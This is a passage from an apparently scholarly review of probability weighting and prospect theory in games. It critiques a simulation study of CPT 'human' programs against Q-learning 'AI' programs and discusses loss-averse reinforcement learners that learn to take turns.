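where A is the area under the weighting curve between 0 and 1. Without weighting, A is one half and she earns nothing. With the 1992 weights, A is about 0.44 and she earns 0.13V, while her expected-utility opponent still earns zero. Two contestants who both weight probabilities earn about 0.08V each, so an expected-utility newcomer whom they recognize cannot invade.

Rieger suggests that results of this kind may help to explain why people weight probabilities. Herold and Netzer (2011), in *Probability Weighting as Evolutionary Second-best*, offer an explanation that does not depend on games. They build on earlier work in which an S-shaped value function is the best that evolution can produce under certain constraints. Such a function distorts choices, and probability weighting can partly compensate for the distortion. If they are right, probability weighting could have spread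 because it improved choices people make alone, and any advantage in games would be a side effect.

### Simulated people against learning programs

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* puts the two kinds of player into repeated two-by-two games. Waldner and colleagues model artificial agents as expected-utility learners and humans as CPT players with the 1992 parameters. Every player is a program, of one of three types:

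- The "AI" uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation and, after every round, moves it 1 percent of the way toward the latest payoff, minus the average payoff, plus the best estimate for the next situation.
- The "learning human" keeps such estimates for each combination of its own and its opponent's actions, forms beliefs about the opponent, and applies the CPT formulas when it chooses.
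- The "aware human" knows the payoffs and does not learn.

Each of the six pairings played each game for 50,000 rounds. The learners remembered either nothing or the last two rounds (16 possible histories). The human players' reference point followed one of three rules: a moving average of their own payoffs, the value they expected given their beliefs, or a moving average of the opponent's payoffs. All players chose almost at random when two actions differed in value by less than 0.1.

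| Game | Two aware humans | Pairs that include a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | Nearly all defect, with two exceptions that involve the learning human |
| Matching pennies | Even mix | With memory, the learning human favors one action by up to 9 to 1, yet payoffs stay nearly even |
| Stag hunt | Both take the risk | Most pairs take the risk; two AIs play safe without memory and mix evenly with it |
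| Battle of the sexes | Each insists on its own favorite, and both earn 0 | Without memory, the aware human gets its favorite; the learning human never earns more than a different type of opponent |
| Chicken | Both go straight and earn −10 each round | Without memory, the learning human beats the AI under two of the three reference-point rules; with memory, neither has a clear edge |
| Crawford's game | Pure strategies | Pure strategies |
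| Ochs' game | Even mix | Left has a probability of about 0.1 or 0.5 without memory, and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with it |

Waldner and colleagues conclude that when the human players depart from the classical predictions, they typically end up in suboptimal mixtures, but that prospect-theory preferences have no clear effect on who earns more. The second conclusion fits the table, but several of the striking outcomes have causes other than prospect theory.

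The aware human works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action that gives it the highest payoff after that reply. In chicken, it expects a payoff of 1 if it goes straight, because the opponent will swerve, and −1 if it swerves, because the opponent will go straight. It therefore goes straight, and two such players crash in every round. In the battle of the sexes, each goes to its own favorite place and expects the other to follow, so they never meet.

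This reasoning would make sense for a player who moves first and whose opponent sees the move. The best response to an opponent who insists on the other place is to go there, which would pay 2 instead of 0. Waldner and colleagues nevertheless call the reasoning a best-response policy and say that the players had no reason to change after earning nothing.

Prospect theory also has almost no effect on the aware human's choices. This player expects a definite reply, so it weights no probabilities, and its value function keeps payoffs in the same order. An expected-utility player with the same rule would crash too. In matching pennies and Ochs' game, both of the aware human's actions lead to the same payoff after the opponent's reply, so its even mix comes entirely from the rule for ties.

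**Crawford's game.** Waldner and colleagues use this game to show that an equilibrium can fail to exist. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, gives the row player a payoff of a for Top against Left, b for Bottom against Right and 0 otherwise. The column player loses what she wins, and a and b are both positive. Waldner and colleagues print this matrix:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
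| **Top** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

With −1 in the last cell, Top gives the row player a higher payoff than Bottom in both columns, and Right gives the column player a higher payoff than Left in both rows. Top and Right is therefore a pure equilibrium for anyone who prefers more to less. If players settle on pure strategies in this game, that is not evidence that an equilibrium is missing, and learning noise is not needed to explain why two AIs do the same.

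The paper's equilibrium, an even mix, does not fit the matrix even with the sign corrected. With payoffs of 2 and 1, expected-utility players would choose Top and Left a third of the time. An even mix is correct when a = b, and Crawford points out that it then remains an equilibrium whatever the players' attitudes to risk, because neither player can change the distribution of outcomes alone.

For Ochs' game, the paper swaps the two players' values in the expected-utility equilibrium, giving Top 0.2 and Left 0.5 instead of Top 0.5 and Left 0.2. Waldner and colleagues compare their runs with Leclerc's figure of 0.05 for Left and treat the runs that miss it as a sign that equilibrium breaks down. But two clusters of outcomes look more like successful learning than a breakdown. One, with memory, lies at the expected-utility equilibrium. The other, without memory, has Left near 0.1, close to the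 equilibrium in beliefs at 0.12.

They also report that the CPT formulas changed nearly half of the choices in this game under two of the reference-point rules. Near a mixed equilibrium the two actions are almost equally good, so a small distortion can change many choices with little loss in payoff.

The learning human's matches with the AI are the main test of the two kinds of preference, but the two programs also learn differently, since only the learning human tracks the opponent's actions separately. No pairing includes a program that learns like the learning human and maximizes expected utility, so the simulations cannot separate the effect of prospect theory from that of the learning method. In the stag hunt, the CPT formulas changed at most about 0.4 percent of choices, so they can hardly explain why two AIs played safe while most other pairs took the risk.

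The reference points are another weakness. A learning human compares its reference point with its estimates of long-run value, which can be far from the payoff of any round. In the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs lie between −3 and 0, some reference points rose above 20 or fell below −30. In the battle of the sexes, one player chose its worse action about 10 percent of the time, an odd result that Waldner and colleagues attribute to diminishing sensitivity far from the reference point. This effect is mild with an exponent of 0.88, because a difference of one unit still counts as about 0.6 when the values are 20 units from the reference point. The estimates must therefore already have been within about 0.16 of each other for the rule for ties to apply.

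In chicken, some pairs of learners seem to have used their memory to avoid going straight together, much as a mediator would arrange. Each learner in these pairs swerved about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen independently, they would have crashed in 16 percent of rounds and averaged −1.6. Waldner and colleagues report that the learners' average payoffs instead converged to 0 under the two moving-average rules.

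The study uses no human data, and Waldner and colleagues say they do not intend it to predict how people and AI systems behave. The "AI" is a small table of numbers. The "human" learns from experience, but its parameters are ones that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from lotteries with stated odds. *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans*, which includes a first-price auction between CPT bidders and others, also relies on simulation.

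### Learners that compare their rewards

Some earlier simulations used the term loss aversion for something else. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, a paper they first presented in 2018, studied two Q-learning programs that repeatedly choose between a high and a low reward. If both go for the same one, they get nothing. They can settle into a pattern in which one always gets the high reward, or they can take turns. Each learner's utility is its reward minus a penalty for being behind:

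Uᵢ = rᵢ − α·max(0, Rⱼ − Rᵢ),

where rᵢ is its latest reward, and Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the sums of its own and the other's last two rewards. (The full formula has a similar penalty for being ahead, which they set to zero for pure loss aversion.)

Turn-taking appeared sooner with α = 0.5 than with α = 0, both when the learners chose once per round and when they could change direction partway through a round. Without the penalty, the learners that chose once per round took turns reliably only with a very high discount factor and more than 100,000 rounds, while people in the experiment that inspired the study needed about 25 rounds.

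The effect follows from the formula. If one learner always gets the high reward H and the other the low reward L, the second falls behind by 2(H − L) over two rounds. At α = 0.5 its utility is 2L − H, which is negative if H is more than twice L, so it would do better to block the other learner and get nothing. If they take turns getting H, their two-round totals are equal and there is no penalty.

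This is aversion to inequality, and it matches loss aversion in prospect theory only if the player takes the other's reward as its reference point. Loss aversion with a moving reference point can have the opposite effect. In Shalev's model, a player's reward falls from H to L every second round if the players take turns, but never falls if the player always gets L. Taking turns raises the average payoff by (H − L)/2 per round, but at a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 the falls subtract 1.25 times that amount. If rises do not count, the player would therefore rather get L every round.
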